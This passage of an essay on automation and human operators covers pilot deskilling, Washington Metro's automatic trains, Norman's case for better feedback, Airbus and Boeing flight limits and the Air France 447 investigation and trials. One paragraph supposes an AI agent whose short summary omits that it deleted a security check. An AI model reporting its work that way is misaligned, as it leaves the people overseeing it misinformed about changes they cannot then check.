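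The researchers also turned off the system that warns of instrument failures and then made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, a fault like the one that set off the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, 15 pilots slowed until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

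Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they did not directly measure a loss of skill. Skill loss is still the most likely explanation for the navigation errors, because every pilot reported a lot of early training with radio beacons and none reported recent practice. This explanation also fits a 1971 study that the researchers cite, in which pilots who had not flown for four months kept their hand skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and picture their position.

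The researchers suspected that pilots lose these skills when they stop following what the computer does. They asked the pilots what they were thinking about roughly every two minutes. When the computer was navigating, 20 percent of the thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 5 percent when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, but this may be because some people are less attentive and fly worse in any aircraft.

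Budzyń and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring a loss of skill. They followed experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the system was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI. In the three months after, the rate for examinations without AI was 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so a change in the mix of patients or in workload may explain part of the fall. If the rest is loss of skill, it happened quickly and to doctors who were still doing the whole examination themselves, so some skills may fade even when automation only assists.

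### Better routine work, worse recoveries

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, on tasks such as process control and flying drones, supports the claim that people do badly when they have to take over. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers divided tasks into four steps: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted automation as greater if it did more of a given step or extended to later ones. They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1.

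| Outcome | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what the system is doing | −0.29 |
| Workload the operators report | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve routine work and worsen recovery from a failure. The pattern was stronger in experiments comparing automation that only analyzed information with automation that also chose the action, where the correlations were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for work after a failure. But the −0.90 figure comes from only two experiments, so it only weakly supports the popular advice to let the computer analyze and the person decide.

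Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. An experienced crew may recover better than a student because it knows the plant, or worse because a plant can fail in many more ways than a simplified task.

Even if the pattern holds everywhere, it doesn't follow that less automation is better. Suppose operators make 20 routine errors in 10,000 hours with a little automation and 10 with a lot. Either way, the automation fails once in that time, and the operator has a 20 percent chance of botching the recovery with a little automation and a 50 percent chance with a lot. More automation then prevents 10 routine errors and adds an average of 0.3 botched recoveries. It is worse only if a botched recovery does more than about 33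 times as much harm as a routine error, which is unlikely for a spelling checker but could easily be true of an airliner.

### Advice to fly by hand

In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, sent airlines a safety alert about manual flying. The FAA reported an increase in manual handling errors and warned that constant use of automatic systems does not reinforce a pilot's skills. It encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, for instance when workload was low. The alert was only advisory, but later that year the FAA adopted a binding rule that required airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover by hand from stalls and other upsets, and gave them until 2019 to comply.

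A January 2016 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was in a poor position to know how often airline pilots flew by hand and had not made sure that airlines put enough emphasis on manual skills in training. The FAA issued further advice on manual flying in 2017. In 2022 it published longer guidance that treats hand flying, monitoring and the use of automation as parts of the single job of managing the aircraft's path.

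The audit's findings make it hard to tell whether the 2013 advice worked, because relating pilots' skill to their practice requires knowing how much they practiced. Accident rates won't help much either, because fatal airline accidents are rare in the United States. Repeating something like Casner's simulator test every few years would be more informative.

Casner's results also suggest that the kind of practice matters. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but keeps the flight director and the map display is practicing the skill that fades least. Casner and colleagues thought that following the flight director by hand is probably not enough to maintain even instrument scanning skills. They recommended that pilots sometimes fly without the flight director and practice navigating and diagnosing faults more often.

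### The Washington Metro

Washington's Metro went much further than the FAA and handed nearly all its driving back to people. When the system opened in 1976, its trains could accelerate, brake and stop at stations automatically, with a driver in the cab. On June 22, 2009, a train in automatic mode hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing the driver and eight passengers. Metro soon switched to manual driving.

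The failure that led to the collision was in the part of the system that kept trains apart, not in the automation that drove them. That part detected trains through electrical circuits in the track and sent each train a speed limit, which dropped to zero if the track ahead was occupied. It set these limits whether a computer or a person was driving. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), a faulty module near Fort Totten produced a stray signal that looked like the signal for empty track. For five days the circuit there had failed to detect almost every train that crossed it. On June 22 a train moving slowly in heavy traffic came to rest entirely inside the faulty section, and the system authorized the train behind it to travel at 55 miles per hour.

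The driver of that second train pressed the emergency brake, but the NTSB concluded that she did not have enough time to stop after the other train came into full view. The investigators wrote that she had probably come to trust the system and that she had no early sign that it had failed. Controllers could not have warned her, because they were getting about 8,000 track circuit alarms a week. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the failed modules together with Metro's failure to use, throughout its network, a test that would have revealed the fault. Metro had developed the test after two near-collisions in 2005.

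The driver of the stopped train was already driving by hand, against Metro's rules, because he did not trust the automatic station stops, but this did not protect his train. Switching every train to manual driving therefore left Metro still relying on the failed part to keep trains apart. The change may still have been a sensible precaution while Metro checked its track circuits, since a driver who knows another train is close ahead may go slower than the limit. It is harder to justify as a 15-year policy. METRO Magazine reported plans to return the Red Line to automatic driving about five years after the crash, but that return did not last.

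Manual driving had its own problems, particularly trains passing red signals. The Federal Transit Administration's *Stop Signal Overrun Investigation* (2016) sorted these events into three groups: drivers who did not know the track well, trains that departed without permission to move, and poor communication. By 2022 Metro wanted to restore automatic driving, which it had dropped after the automation was blamed for failure. It now argued that most red-signal and station overruns were human error, according to the Washington Examiner's *Metro seeks to bring automatic operation back for Red Line* (2022), and also expected smoother rides and lower costs.

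The overrun figures give Metro's argument only limited support. *Red Signal Overruns* (2025), a report by the independent Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), counted 42 red-signal overruns from January 2021 through April 2025. Of these, 23 involved maintenance vehicles or happened in rail yards, where automatic driving is not available. Another 13 happened on the main line in conditions that would have required manual driving anyway, which leaves 6 that automatic driving could have prevented.

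Automatic driving returned to the Red Line in December 2024. By April, trains had overshot station platforms 217 times, about 38 percent of them by three or more cars, according to Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system*. The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours, automatic train operation* (2025) reports 144 overruns across the whole network in all of 2023. The safety commission refused to let Metro expand the system to other lines, saying that it "cannot be relied upon to make station stops at fixed locations", as quoted in WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive on Green and Yellow* (2025).

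Metro's general manager, Randy Clarke, replied that the overruns were not a safety issue. He put the Red Line's reliability at 99.99 percent, with 30 overruns in April, according to WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025). The commission disagreed, and WMSC (2026) explains that a train that overshoots a platform could hit people working on the track, and its passengers might not be able to get out safely in an emergency. The commission approved the expansion in May, after Metro had begun software updates and other measures, and trains on every line were running automatically by mid-June 2025.

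A year later, WMATA's *Safety and System Readiness Update* (2026), from the authority that runs Metro, reported no red-signal overruns in automatic mode since the systemwide launch. It credited automatic driving with cutting the average trip from 25 minutes to 23.5 and the operating cost per mile from $13.25 to $12.38. But it reported an average of 7.5 station overruns a day, or about 2,700 a year. That is 19 times the 2023 figure, though Metro may now be recording overruns more thoroughly.

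The absence of red-signal overruns so far is encouraging but proves little. Six preventable overruns in 52 months is about 1.4 a year, and at that rate roughly one year in four would pass without any, even with manual driving. The gains in speed and cost are easier to establish. On safety, Metro has probably traded a few dangerous errors for many, mostly minor ones.

The new arrangement also creates the situation that Bainbridge described. According to WMSC's *Red Signal Overruns* (2024), Metro plans to keep manual driving for slippery rails, stretches where trains in both directions share one track, and places where crews are working. Drivers therefore get less routine practice but still have to drive in difficult conditions. If the loss of practice made them 50% more likely to pass a red signal in those conditions, the 13 main-line overruns of that kind would rise to 19 or 20, and the increase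 would cancel out the 6 that automatic driving prevents. Nobody has shown that this is happening, but Metro could find out by tracking red-signal overruns in manual mode separately.

### Practice without less automation

The main objection to giving tasks back to human operators is that they will again make the errors that automation prevented. A commuter train engineer who reads text messages will miss signals however much he has practiced, and a fighter pilot who has passed out cannot use his skills. Removing automation to preserve skill means accepting more of these errors every day in exchange for better recoveries on the rare occasions when automation would have failed.

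The usual reply is that operators can practice without giving up the automation. An airline pilot can fly one quiet approach a week by hand and use the autopilot for the rest. A train driver can drive manually on a dry afternoon instead of waiting for the first snow of winter. This is close to Bainbridge's suggestion that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, and it exposes passengers to much less risk than giving the whole task back to the operator.

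But the practice has to cover the skills people forget. In Casner's study, pilots who said their regular training included puzzling instrument readings handled the instrument failures no better than the others. The researchers suggested that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. Pilots who rehearse the same faults every year may handle those well but still struggle to diagnose a new one.

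Practice also restores an operator's skill but not their awareness of what the automation is doing. A pilot who flew by hand yesterday may still not know what the autopilot has been doing for the past hour. Having the operator do part of the task may help. In an experiment with a simulated weapons system, *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), pilots steered least accurately under fully manual control. But they responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they decided whether to fire than when the computer did both. The psychologist Donald Norman preferred instead to keep the automation and make it show much more clearly what it is doing.

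## Poor feedback as the cause: whether the choice is between more and less automation

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, published 1990), Norman thought that people who blamed accidents on "overautomation" had misidentified the problem. He agreed with Bainbridge that operators who only watch lose track of what is happening, but he thought this was mainly because automatic systems worked silently, so the crew learned of a problem only when the system could no longer compensate for it. If he was right, designers can fix much of the problem without changing how much the machine does.

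### Three cases from aviation

On February 19, 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet toward Los Angeles when its outer right engine lost power. The other engines pushed the nose to the right, and the autopilot compensated by turning the control wheel further and further left. It could not use the rudder, which pilots normally use to correct for a failed engine, and it eventually reached its limit. The aircraft rolled over and fell more than 31,000 feet before the captain regained control. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

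Norman wrote that by then the crew had too little time to work out what was wrong. The NTSB was more critical of the crew. According to its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), they knew the engine had failed, and the first officer (the copilot) pointed out the falling airspeed and later the bank. The captain left the autopilot on for 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine trouble began, although the procedure in his training manual was to trim the rudder and disconnect the autopilot. The NTSB called this "more than enough time" and concluded that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor his instruments.

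The NTSB report still supports Norman's main point. For most of those minutes the instruments showed the wings nearly level, and the heading drifted by only about 4 degrees. Apart from the airspeed, the only sign of trouble was the position of the control wheel, which the autopilot held 6 to 10 degrees to the left at first and about 23 degrees by the end. Pilots do not normally check the wheel's position. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". A simple alert set to sound once the wheel had turned 15 degrees would have gone off before the autopilot reached its limit.

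Norman's example of a fuel leak comes from a report that a captain filed with NASA in 1987. Soon after his three-engine aircraft leveled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer said it was odd that the level in tank 3 was falling when all the engines were drawing fuel from tank 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin, then noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft started to roll. Fuel was pouring from one wing, and the autopilot had been quietly correcting for an imbalance of about 2,000 pounds. Neither pilot had noticed the wheel turning in front of them. When Norman took part in an informal re-creation in a NASA simulator, the second officer, who had read the original report, also missed the wheel's position.

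In the remaining case, automation played no part. In June 1979 an Air New England commuter aircraft was approaching Hyannis, on Cape Cod, at night in fog. The first officer remarked that they were too low, but the captain, who was flying, did not answer. According to Norman, this captain rarely answered and often flew low. He was also the airline's president and had just hired the first officer, who did not take over. The aircraft crashed into woods and the captain died. Norman believed the captain had been incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The NTSB was less certain. According to the Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, it found that the captain's poor physical condition had probably impaired him seriously, and that weak crew coordination had contributed.

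The Hyannis crash matters most to Norman's argument because the first officer lost track of another person, in much the same way that crews lose track of an autopilot. The other two cases also fit the ordinary automation explanation, in which an autopilot takes over and the crew stops following what it is doing. United Airlines had seen failures like the one at Hyannis in its simulator. When captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognize and correct the problem.

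The Hyannis crash shows only that this kind of failure can happen without automation. Automation could still make it much more common. A healthy captain usually answers when spoken to, while the autopilots of the 1980s gave no commentary on what they were doing.

### A silent autopilot and a talking first officer

Norman tried to isolate the effect of feedback with two thought experiments. In one, a captain hands control to the autopilot, and in the other, to the first officer, who flies by hand. In both cases the captain stops flying and starts supervising. Norman argued that, from the captain's point of view, the first officer is also a kind of automation.

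Suppose that an engine slowly loses power or a tank starts to leak. The autopilot will compensate, and the crew will notice only by chance. The first officer will also compensate, but will probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". That remark is enough to make the captain look for the cause, even if the first officer doesn't know it. This is roughly what happened in the fuel leak, where the second officer mentioned the gauge reading without understanding it.

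The comparison is useful because the captain is not handling the controls in either version, and the only difference is whether anyone comments. But it assumes an unusually good first officer. The first officer on the China Airlines flight did speak up, but he was busy with the radio when the bank began, and the captain lost control anyway. The first officer at Hyannis spoke up, got no answer and did not insist. Norman had not yet tested his prediction, though he was planning an experiment.

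He also had a convincing explanation for why so many systems are silent. An engineer asked to build a device that keeps an aircraft level has finished once the aircraft stays level. The device can do that without reporting anything, and the crew needs a report only when something unexpected happens, so reporting is easy to leave out.

### Less intelligent or more intelligent

Norman concluded that the automation of his time was at an awkward intermediate level. It could take over from people in normal conditions, but it could not handle every abnormal one or keep people informed as a colleague would. He wrote that it "should either be made less intelligent or more so".

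On the China Airlines flight, a less intelligent autopilot might have corrected by no more than 10 degrees and then handed back control with a loud warning. The captain would have had to fly by hand earlier, while the aircraft was still easy to control. A more intelligent autopilot might have detected that it was correcting more than usual and announced it. An even more intelligent one might have used the rudder and descended without help to 37,000 feet, where the aircraft could cruise on three engines.

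People who want less automation could support the first of these designs, and people who want more could support the last. Norman's diagnosis is compatible with both, so choosing between them requires more evidence about what each would cost and how reliably engineers could build it. He leaned toward more automation, and wrote that the problem was that automation was not powerful enough, rather than too powerful.

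Norman (2014) later applied the argument to cars in *The Human Side of Automation*. He welcomed fully automated cars but thought partly automated ones were dangerous, because drivers would stop paying attention and then have only a second or two to react, whereas pilots at cruising altitude may have minutes. Until full automation arrived, he wanted drivers to keep deciding where to turn and how fast to go, while the car handled the precise steering and braking. He called this collaboration rather than supervision.

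If an intermediate level of automation is the most dangerous, automating gradually is risky. A carmaker that automates one more task each year may have to sell cars at that level before it can offer its safest designs.

### Automation and control as separate quantities

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman went further in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and rejected the single scale from less to more automation. He objected that on the ten-level scale, and on SAE's levels for cars, more automation always means less human control. He proposed measuring how much the computer does separately from how much the person controls, which gives four combinations of high and low. He described how a hospital could use each combination to give a patient pain medication.

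| Automation | Human control | Everyday example | Pain medication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Mousetrap | A drip gives a fixed dose |
| Low | High | Bicycle | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, within preset limits |
| High | Low | Airbag | Sensors and software choose the dose |
| High | High | Phone camera | The patient asks for doses, and software adjusts them and explains any limit |

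Shneiderman's most persuasive example is the phone camera. It sets the focus and exposure and corrects for shaking hands, but the user chooses the shot, sees it before taking it, and can tap the screen to correct the focus. Removing the automation would give most people less control over how their pictures turn out. But Shneiderman did not want every system to work this way. An airbag must inflate before anyone could approve it, and a pianist wants to play without help.

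Shneiderman acknowledged that the framework lacks an agreed measure of control. He treated spell checking as automation that preserves the user's control, while *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of such frameworks, rates a word processor with a spell-checker low on both scales. He also acknowledged that operators can lose skill and attention, which can leave them formally in control but unable to exercise it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of high-speed trading programs, which could destabilize a market before a trader could react.

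A more basic problem is that a high overall level of control can hide a person's lack of say in the decision most likely to cause or prevent an accident. In the pain medication example, suppose a patient using the most advanced design asks for another dose and the software calculates that it could be fatal. The software will refuse, as it should, so the patient has no control over this dose despite having a lot of control over ordinary ones.

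### Limits that pilots can and cannot override

Airbus and Boeing have differed on whether the pilot or the software should have final control. In both companies' computer-controlled airliners, the software sets limits on values such as bank angle and speed. Airbus uses "hard" limits, which the pilot cannot exceed while the system is working normally, whereas Boeing uses "soft" limits, which the pilot can override.

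*Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a report for the Air Line Pilots Association, describes how the Airbus A330 and the Boeing 777 handle flight limits. The A330's computers will not let the pilot bank beyond 67 degrees or, with the flaps up, pull more than 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity). In the 777, the controls become heavier near a limit and warnings go off, but a pilot who keeps pulling will exceed it. The pilot can also turn off the 777's flight computers with a guarded switch.

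The main argument for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee everything. Rogers cited an Airbus A320 that landed in Warsaw in 1993. Its software blocked reverse thrust until both main wheels carried enough weight, to stop pilots from using it in the air by mistake. The aircraft skimmed over water on the runway, so the software did not detect the landing, and by the time the reversers became available there was too little runway left. This was a landing lockout, not a flight limit, but it shows how a rule that prevents one kind of pilot error can cause an accident its designers never considered.

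The main argument for hard limits is that in an emergency the pilot can pull as hard as possible without worrying about stalling or breaking the aircraft. Rogers and his colleagues tested this by flying both types in simulated escapes from rising terrain. They started each escape in a gentle descent and compared a smooth pull with a hard one. These are the heights the aircraft lost before they began to climb:

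| Aircraft | Smooth pull | Hard pull |
|---|---|---|
| A330, set for landing | 75 feet | 35 feet |
| A330, flaps and wheels up | 68 feet | 40 feet |
| 777, set for landing | 50 feet | 67 feet |
| 777, flaps and wheels up | 80 feet | 60 feet |

The pilots pulled the A330's stick all the way back, which worked both times, but in the 777 they had to judge how hard to pull. With the aircraft set for landing, the hard pull lost more height than the smooth one, and it used up so much speed that the 777 stopped climbing after gaining 900 feet. There were only a few runs, and the two aircraft flew at different weights and speeds, so we can't tell from the results which is better overall. But Rogers' team found no distinct advantage for soft limits in these escapes. The pilots still preferred soft limits because situations might arise that the designers had not foreseen, though they called this a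 subjective judgment.

Both sides have also cited the China Airlines dive as evidence. Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, reported that the crew pulled more than 5 g while recovering, which tore off parts of the tail but saved everyone on board. An Airbus would have limited them to 2.5 g. John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, replied that an Airbus would have given up altitude to keep its speed and so would not have gone into the dive. Both claims could be true, since hard limits may prevent some emergencies and make others harder to escape.

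Accident statistics do not yet show which effect is larger. Airbus (2023) reported 89 percent fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of aircraft with such protections, but it counted the Boeing 777 and 787 among the protected types, so the figure supports having limits of some kind without showing whether hard or soft limits are safer. SKYbrary's *SE040*, an industry safety measure for new aircraft, likewise calls for "hard or soft limits" without specifying which.

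These aircraft partly support Shneiderman's claim, because both are highly automated but pilots have more authority in one than in the other. Each manufacturer still had to decide what happens when the pilot pulls past 2.5 g. Clearer warnings can help a pilot judge whether to pull that hard, but they cannot determine whether the pilot should have the final say. The conflicting instructions at Überlingen likewise required a rule about which to follow, which clearer warnings could not supply.

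### The difficulty of giving good feedback

Another objection to Norman's remedy is that operators often have too much feedback already. The crew at Three Mile Island, for example, faced more than 100 alarms. Norman agreed that alarms were a bad model for feedback, because each instrument sounds its own warning at a fixed threshold, whatever else is happening. He wanted feedback more like the ordinary conversation of a good crew, which keeps everyone informed without demanding their attention.

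He admitted that "we do not yet know how" to build this. Existing attempts gave people too little information or too many unwanted comments. He wrote that any competent programmer could create an alert for a turning control wheel or a draining tank, but that the next problem would involve a different part of the aircraft. A general solution would have to account for how the parts affect one another, and nobody could build that in 1989.

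This weakens his case considerably as advice for the designers of his time. They knew how to remove an automatic function, but the best version of his remedy depended on something not yet invented. By 2014 he could point to good examples, such as steering wheels that vibrate when the car leaves its lane and parking sensors that beep faster as an obstacle gets closer. But each warns of a single known danger, and he still thought that too many signals were worse than too few.

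### AI systems that explain themselves

With current AI systems, the objection that nobody knows how to build a general commentator is largely out of date. A language model given the fuel readings and valve settings can point out that tank 3 should not be emptying, even if nobody programmed it to look for that fault. Unlike a warning light, it can also answer the crew's questions.

They only partly answer the objection about overload. A model could condense 100 alarms into two sentences, but it would have to leave out information, and the crew might never learn what was missing. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to change 300 lines of code and reads only its four-sentence summary. If the summary doesn't mention that the agent deleted a security check, the programmer is as badly informed as the China Airlines captain was, but probably feels better informed than the captain did.

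A model's explanation may also not match what the system did or why, because it is text that the model generates. The 747's control wheel could not be wrong in this way, because its position was a direct result of what the autopilot was doing. Designers who add explanations should therefore keep the direct readings too, so that operators can check the explanations against them.

Explanations also take time. A 15-word sentence takes about six seconds to say, during which a car traveling at 60 miles per hour covers more than 500 feet. Spoken explanations could have helped the China Airlines crew, who had more than three minutes, but they are of little use to a driver who has to brake within two seconds.

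Better feedback would not answer the objection about who has the last word. An aircraft with a hard limit of 2.5 g would still not exceed it, even if it displayed the reason to the pilot. If the limit were soft, the pilot could use that explanation to decide whether to keep pulling.

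## What counts as the cause: accident investigation in aviation

The hard limits on an Airbus protect it from stalling only while its flight computers have reliable airspeed data. On June 1, 2009, the computers of Air France Flight 447 lost that data over the Atlantic, probably because of ice. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators reconstructed the last minutes almost second by second, and hardly anyone disputes their timeline. Yet one French court acquitted the airline and the manufacturer in 2023, and another convicted both in 2026.

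The courts could disagree because a timeline shows only what happened and in what order, and somebody still has to decide which of those events to call causes.

### From a timeline to a cause

The timeline of Flight 447 took two years to complete because the flight recorders lay on the seabed, 3,900 meters down. After a search team recovered them in May 2011, the BEA, the French air accident agency, had two hours of cockpit sound and about 1,300 kinds of flight data. According to the BEA's *Final Report* (2012), these recordings showed that the control surfaces moved as the pilots commanded throughout the flight and that the engines worked normally.

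Investigators then ask whether the accident would have happened without each event. On its own, this test counts too many events as causes. Flight 447 would not have crashed if Air France had canceled it, but nobody calls the decision to fly a cause. So investigators keep only the events that departed from some norm or that somebody could reasonably have changed. They will pick out the pilots' errors if they compare the pilots' actions with the manual, or the alarms if they compare those with what a good alarm should do.

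The test can also miss a cause. Suppose an engine stops because its fuel valve has jammed, and the tank was empty anyway. The engine would have stopped without the jam, and it would also have stopped with a full tank, so neither fault passes the test. Annex 13, the international standard for air accident investigation, has a looser category, the contributing factor, that helps with such cases. It covers anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Poor training usually fits this definition better than it fits the strict test.

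Every cause has causes of its own, so investigators also have to decide when to stop asking why. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen wrote in 1990 that they tend to stop when they run out of evidence, when they reach something familiar enough to serve as an explanation, or when they reach something they know how to fix. An operator's mistake often meets all three conditions. The evidence may run out because the operator died, mistakes are a familiar explanation, and the employer can retrain or dismiss people.

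Some people stop looking for causes once they find a human error. After two trains collided head-on in Greece in February 2023, killing 57 people, news media reported that the prime minister had blamed "tragic human error". Young (2024), in *The Role of Human Factors in Transport Accident Investigation*, contrasts this with a near miss among British track workers in 2014. A lookout had failed to warn them of a train, which seemed to explain the incident. But the investigators asked why he had failed, found problems in the design of the task and the equipment, and aimed their recommendations at those problems.

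Knowing the outcome makes it harder to judge what people did. In a 1995 experiment on hindsight bias by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, 24 percent of the participants who knew only that a flood was possible thought a city should pay for a precaution against it. Of those who learned that the flood had happened, 57 percent called the city negligent for not paying. Experts are prone to a similar bias. In a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, anesthesiologists were about 30 percentage points less likely to approve of the same care when the patient's injury was permanent than when it was temporary.

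Investigators can reduce the bias by working out what the operator could see and hear at each moment, and by looking at people who faced the same problem without having an accident, both of which the BEA did when it investigated Flight 447.

### Why safety investigators do not assign blame

Annex 13, issued by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and states that "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". States may still prosecute or hear lawsuits, but must do so separately.

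The main reason is practical, since a mechanic who expects to be prosecuted has good reason not to mention a shortcut that everyone in the hangar takes, and then nobody will correct it. Young advises investigators, who need witnesses' trust, to say at the start of an interview that they are not looking for blame. Annex 13 also restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for purposes other than accident investigation, though a state can release them if it decides the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. US law keeps the NTSB's finding of probable cause out of damages suits.

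The separation between investigating an accident and assigning blame works better in law than in press coverage. A finding that a pilot's inputs caused a crash reads like blame, even if the report states on its first page that it assigns none. Young recommends describing what people did and avoiding words such as "error" and "violation".

### The last minutes of Flight 447

The flight left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with three pilots. Around 2 a.m. UTC, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in charge. The one flying had 2,936 hours of experience, and the one monitoring him had 6,547. The aircraft was on autopilot at 35,000 feet, on the edge of a layer of cloud, when ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed.

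The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to a mode without protection against stalling. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, is too steep and the wings lose much of their lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The flying copilot took the controls and pulled the nose up. The stall warning sounded briefly, twice. |
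| 2:10:16 | The monitoring copilot said "we've lost the speeds". The nose was rising toward 11 degrees. |
| 2:10:36 | The left airspeed display worked again and showed 223 knots, about 50 less than before. The aircraft was near 37,000 feet and climbing, although the monitoring copilot had asked several times for a descent. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning began to sound continuously. The flying copilot selected full thrust and pulled the nose up. |
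| About 2:11:06 | All three airspeed displays agreed again, at 185 knots. |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returned. The aircraft had peaked at about 38,000 feet and was falling through 35,000 at 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning stopped after 54 seconds. |
| About 2:12:17 | The flying copilot lowered the nose, and the stall warning started again. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hit the sea with its nose 16 degrees up. |

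A lot in this sequence supports the operator explanation. After the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft would have stayed close to level if the copilot had corrected the roll gently and otherwise left the stick alone. The correct speeds were back on every display within about a minute. Nobody in the cockpit mentioned the stall warning. The BEA found the first pull on the stick fairly easy to understand as the reaction of a startled pilot who had just lost some height, but not the pulling that followed. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) reported that the agency had explained most but not all of these inputs.

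The automation explanation also has a lot of support. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but the cockpit screen didn't show this to the crew. It listed the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and displayed a maximum speed but no minimum. This may have led the flying copilot to fear that he was going too fast, which a pilot would respond to by raising the nose. A different alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. The flight director display disappeared and reappeared several times, and at one point it directed him to raise the nose while the stall warning was sounding.

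The stall warning had a serious flaw. It stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the angle-of-attack readings it relied on. Flight 447 was falling so steeply that its measured speed dropped that low. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning came back. On at least two occasions he responded by pulling the nose up again, and the warning stopped.

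This flaw probably didn't decide the outcome, though it is the most famous detail of the accident. The warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds before it first stopped, and the BEA thought that by then it was doubtless too late to recover.

Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise before Flight 447, and the BEA found that they never applied the emergency maneuver either. Almost all of those who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. The pilots in Casner's simulator tests had similar trouble with false airspeed readings, so it would be unfair to call the crew of Flight 447 unusually careless for missing the procedure or doubting the first warnings. But the earlier crews had not strayed far from their flight paths. Flight 447 differed in its long climb, which is also the part that the BEA explained least well.

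### Four places to stop

The BEA's analysis contains answers to a series of "why" questions. Someone could stop at any answer, and each would suggest a different remedy.

| Question | The BEA's answer | Remedy if the inquiry stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the aircraft fall? | The copilot kept raising the nose until it stalled, and nobody corrected this. | Stall protection that survives the loss of airspeed data |
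| Why did the crew not recover? | They never recognized the stall, and no visual display confirmed the spoken warning. | A better warning and an angle-of-attack display |
| Why were they so unprepared? | They had never trained at high altitude for hand flying or for lost airspeed. | New simulator exercises |
| Why had nobody required that training? | The airline, the manufacturer and the regulators relied on the existing procedure, and incident reports had not revealed that crews weren't using it. | Better incident reporting and more realistic assumptions about crews |

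The first row gives the operator explanation and leads to more automation. The second gives the automation explanation, but its remedy is better feedback, as Norman would have wanted, rather than less automation. The last two rows fit neither explanation very well because they concern decisions people made on the ground years before the flight.

The BEA did not choose a single explanation. Its verdict lists "causes", in the plural, in a style that FlightGlobal called unusual. The verdict opens with a sequence of six events, five of which concern what the crew did or failed to notice. It then lists the factors that explain those events, most of which concern training, cockpit displays and the handling of earlier incidents. Quoted separately, the two lists give different accounts of the accident.

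### An acquittal and a conviction

The criminal courts, by contrast, had to decide whether Air France and Airbus had been negligent and whether that negligence had caused the deaths. The pilots were dead and could not stand trial.

Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but an appeal chamber sent it to trial in 2021. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. It found they had been imprudent but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

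Courts that insist on certainty will tend to let off those who acted long before an accident, because the "would it have happened without this?" test can be applied with most confidence to the last few actions. Investigators can calculate what an A330 does if the pilot leaves the stick alone, but not what a frightened copilot would have done after two more simulator sessions. The commission on Three Mile Island had the same difficulty with the control room.

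Prosecutors had themselves asked the trial court to drop the charges, but they appealed anyway and later sought a conviction. After hearing the case again in late 2025, the Paris appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter on May 21, 2026. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), each company received the maximum fine of €225,000. In Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the court listed four faults by Airbus and two by Air France:

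- Airbus did not program the cockpit screen to show the origin of the failure in its first seconds.
- Airbus had not introduced a new procedure for recovering from stalls before the accident.
- Airbus kept the failure in the category "major" when a rating of "hazardous" would have led to corrective action.
- Airbus was slow to tell airlines what it knew about icing of the probes.
- Air France did not train its crews for the situation they met.
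- Air France did not make proper use of reports from its own crews, who had repeatedly had such incidents in 2008 and 2009.

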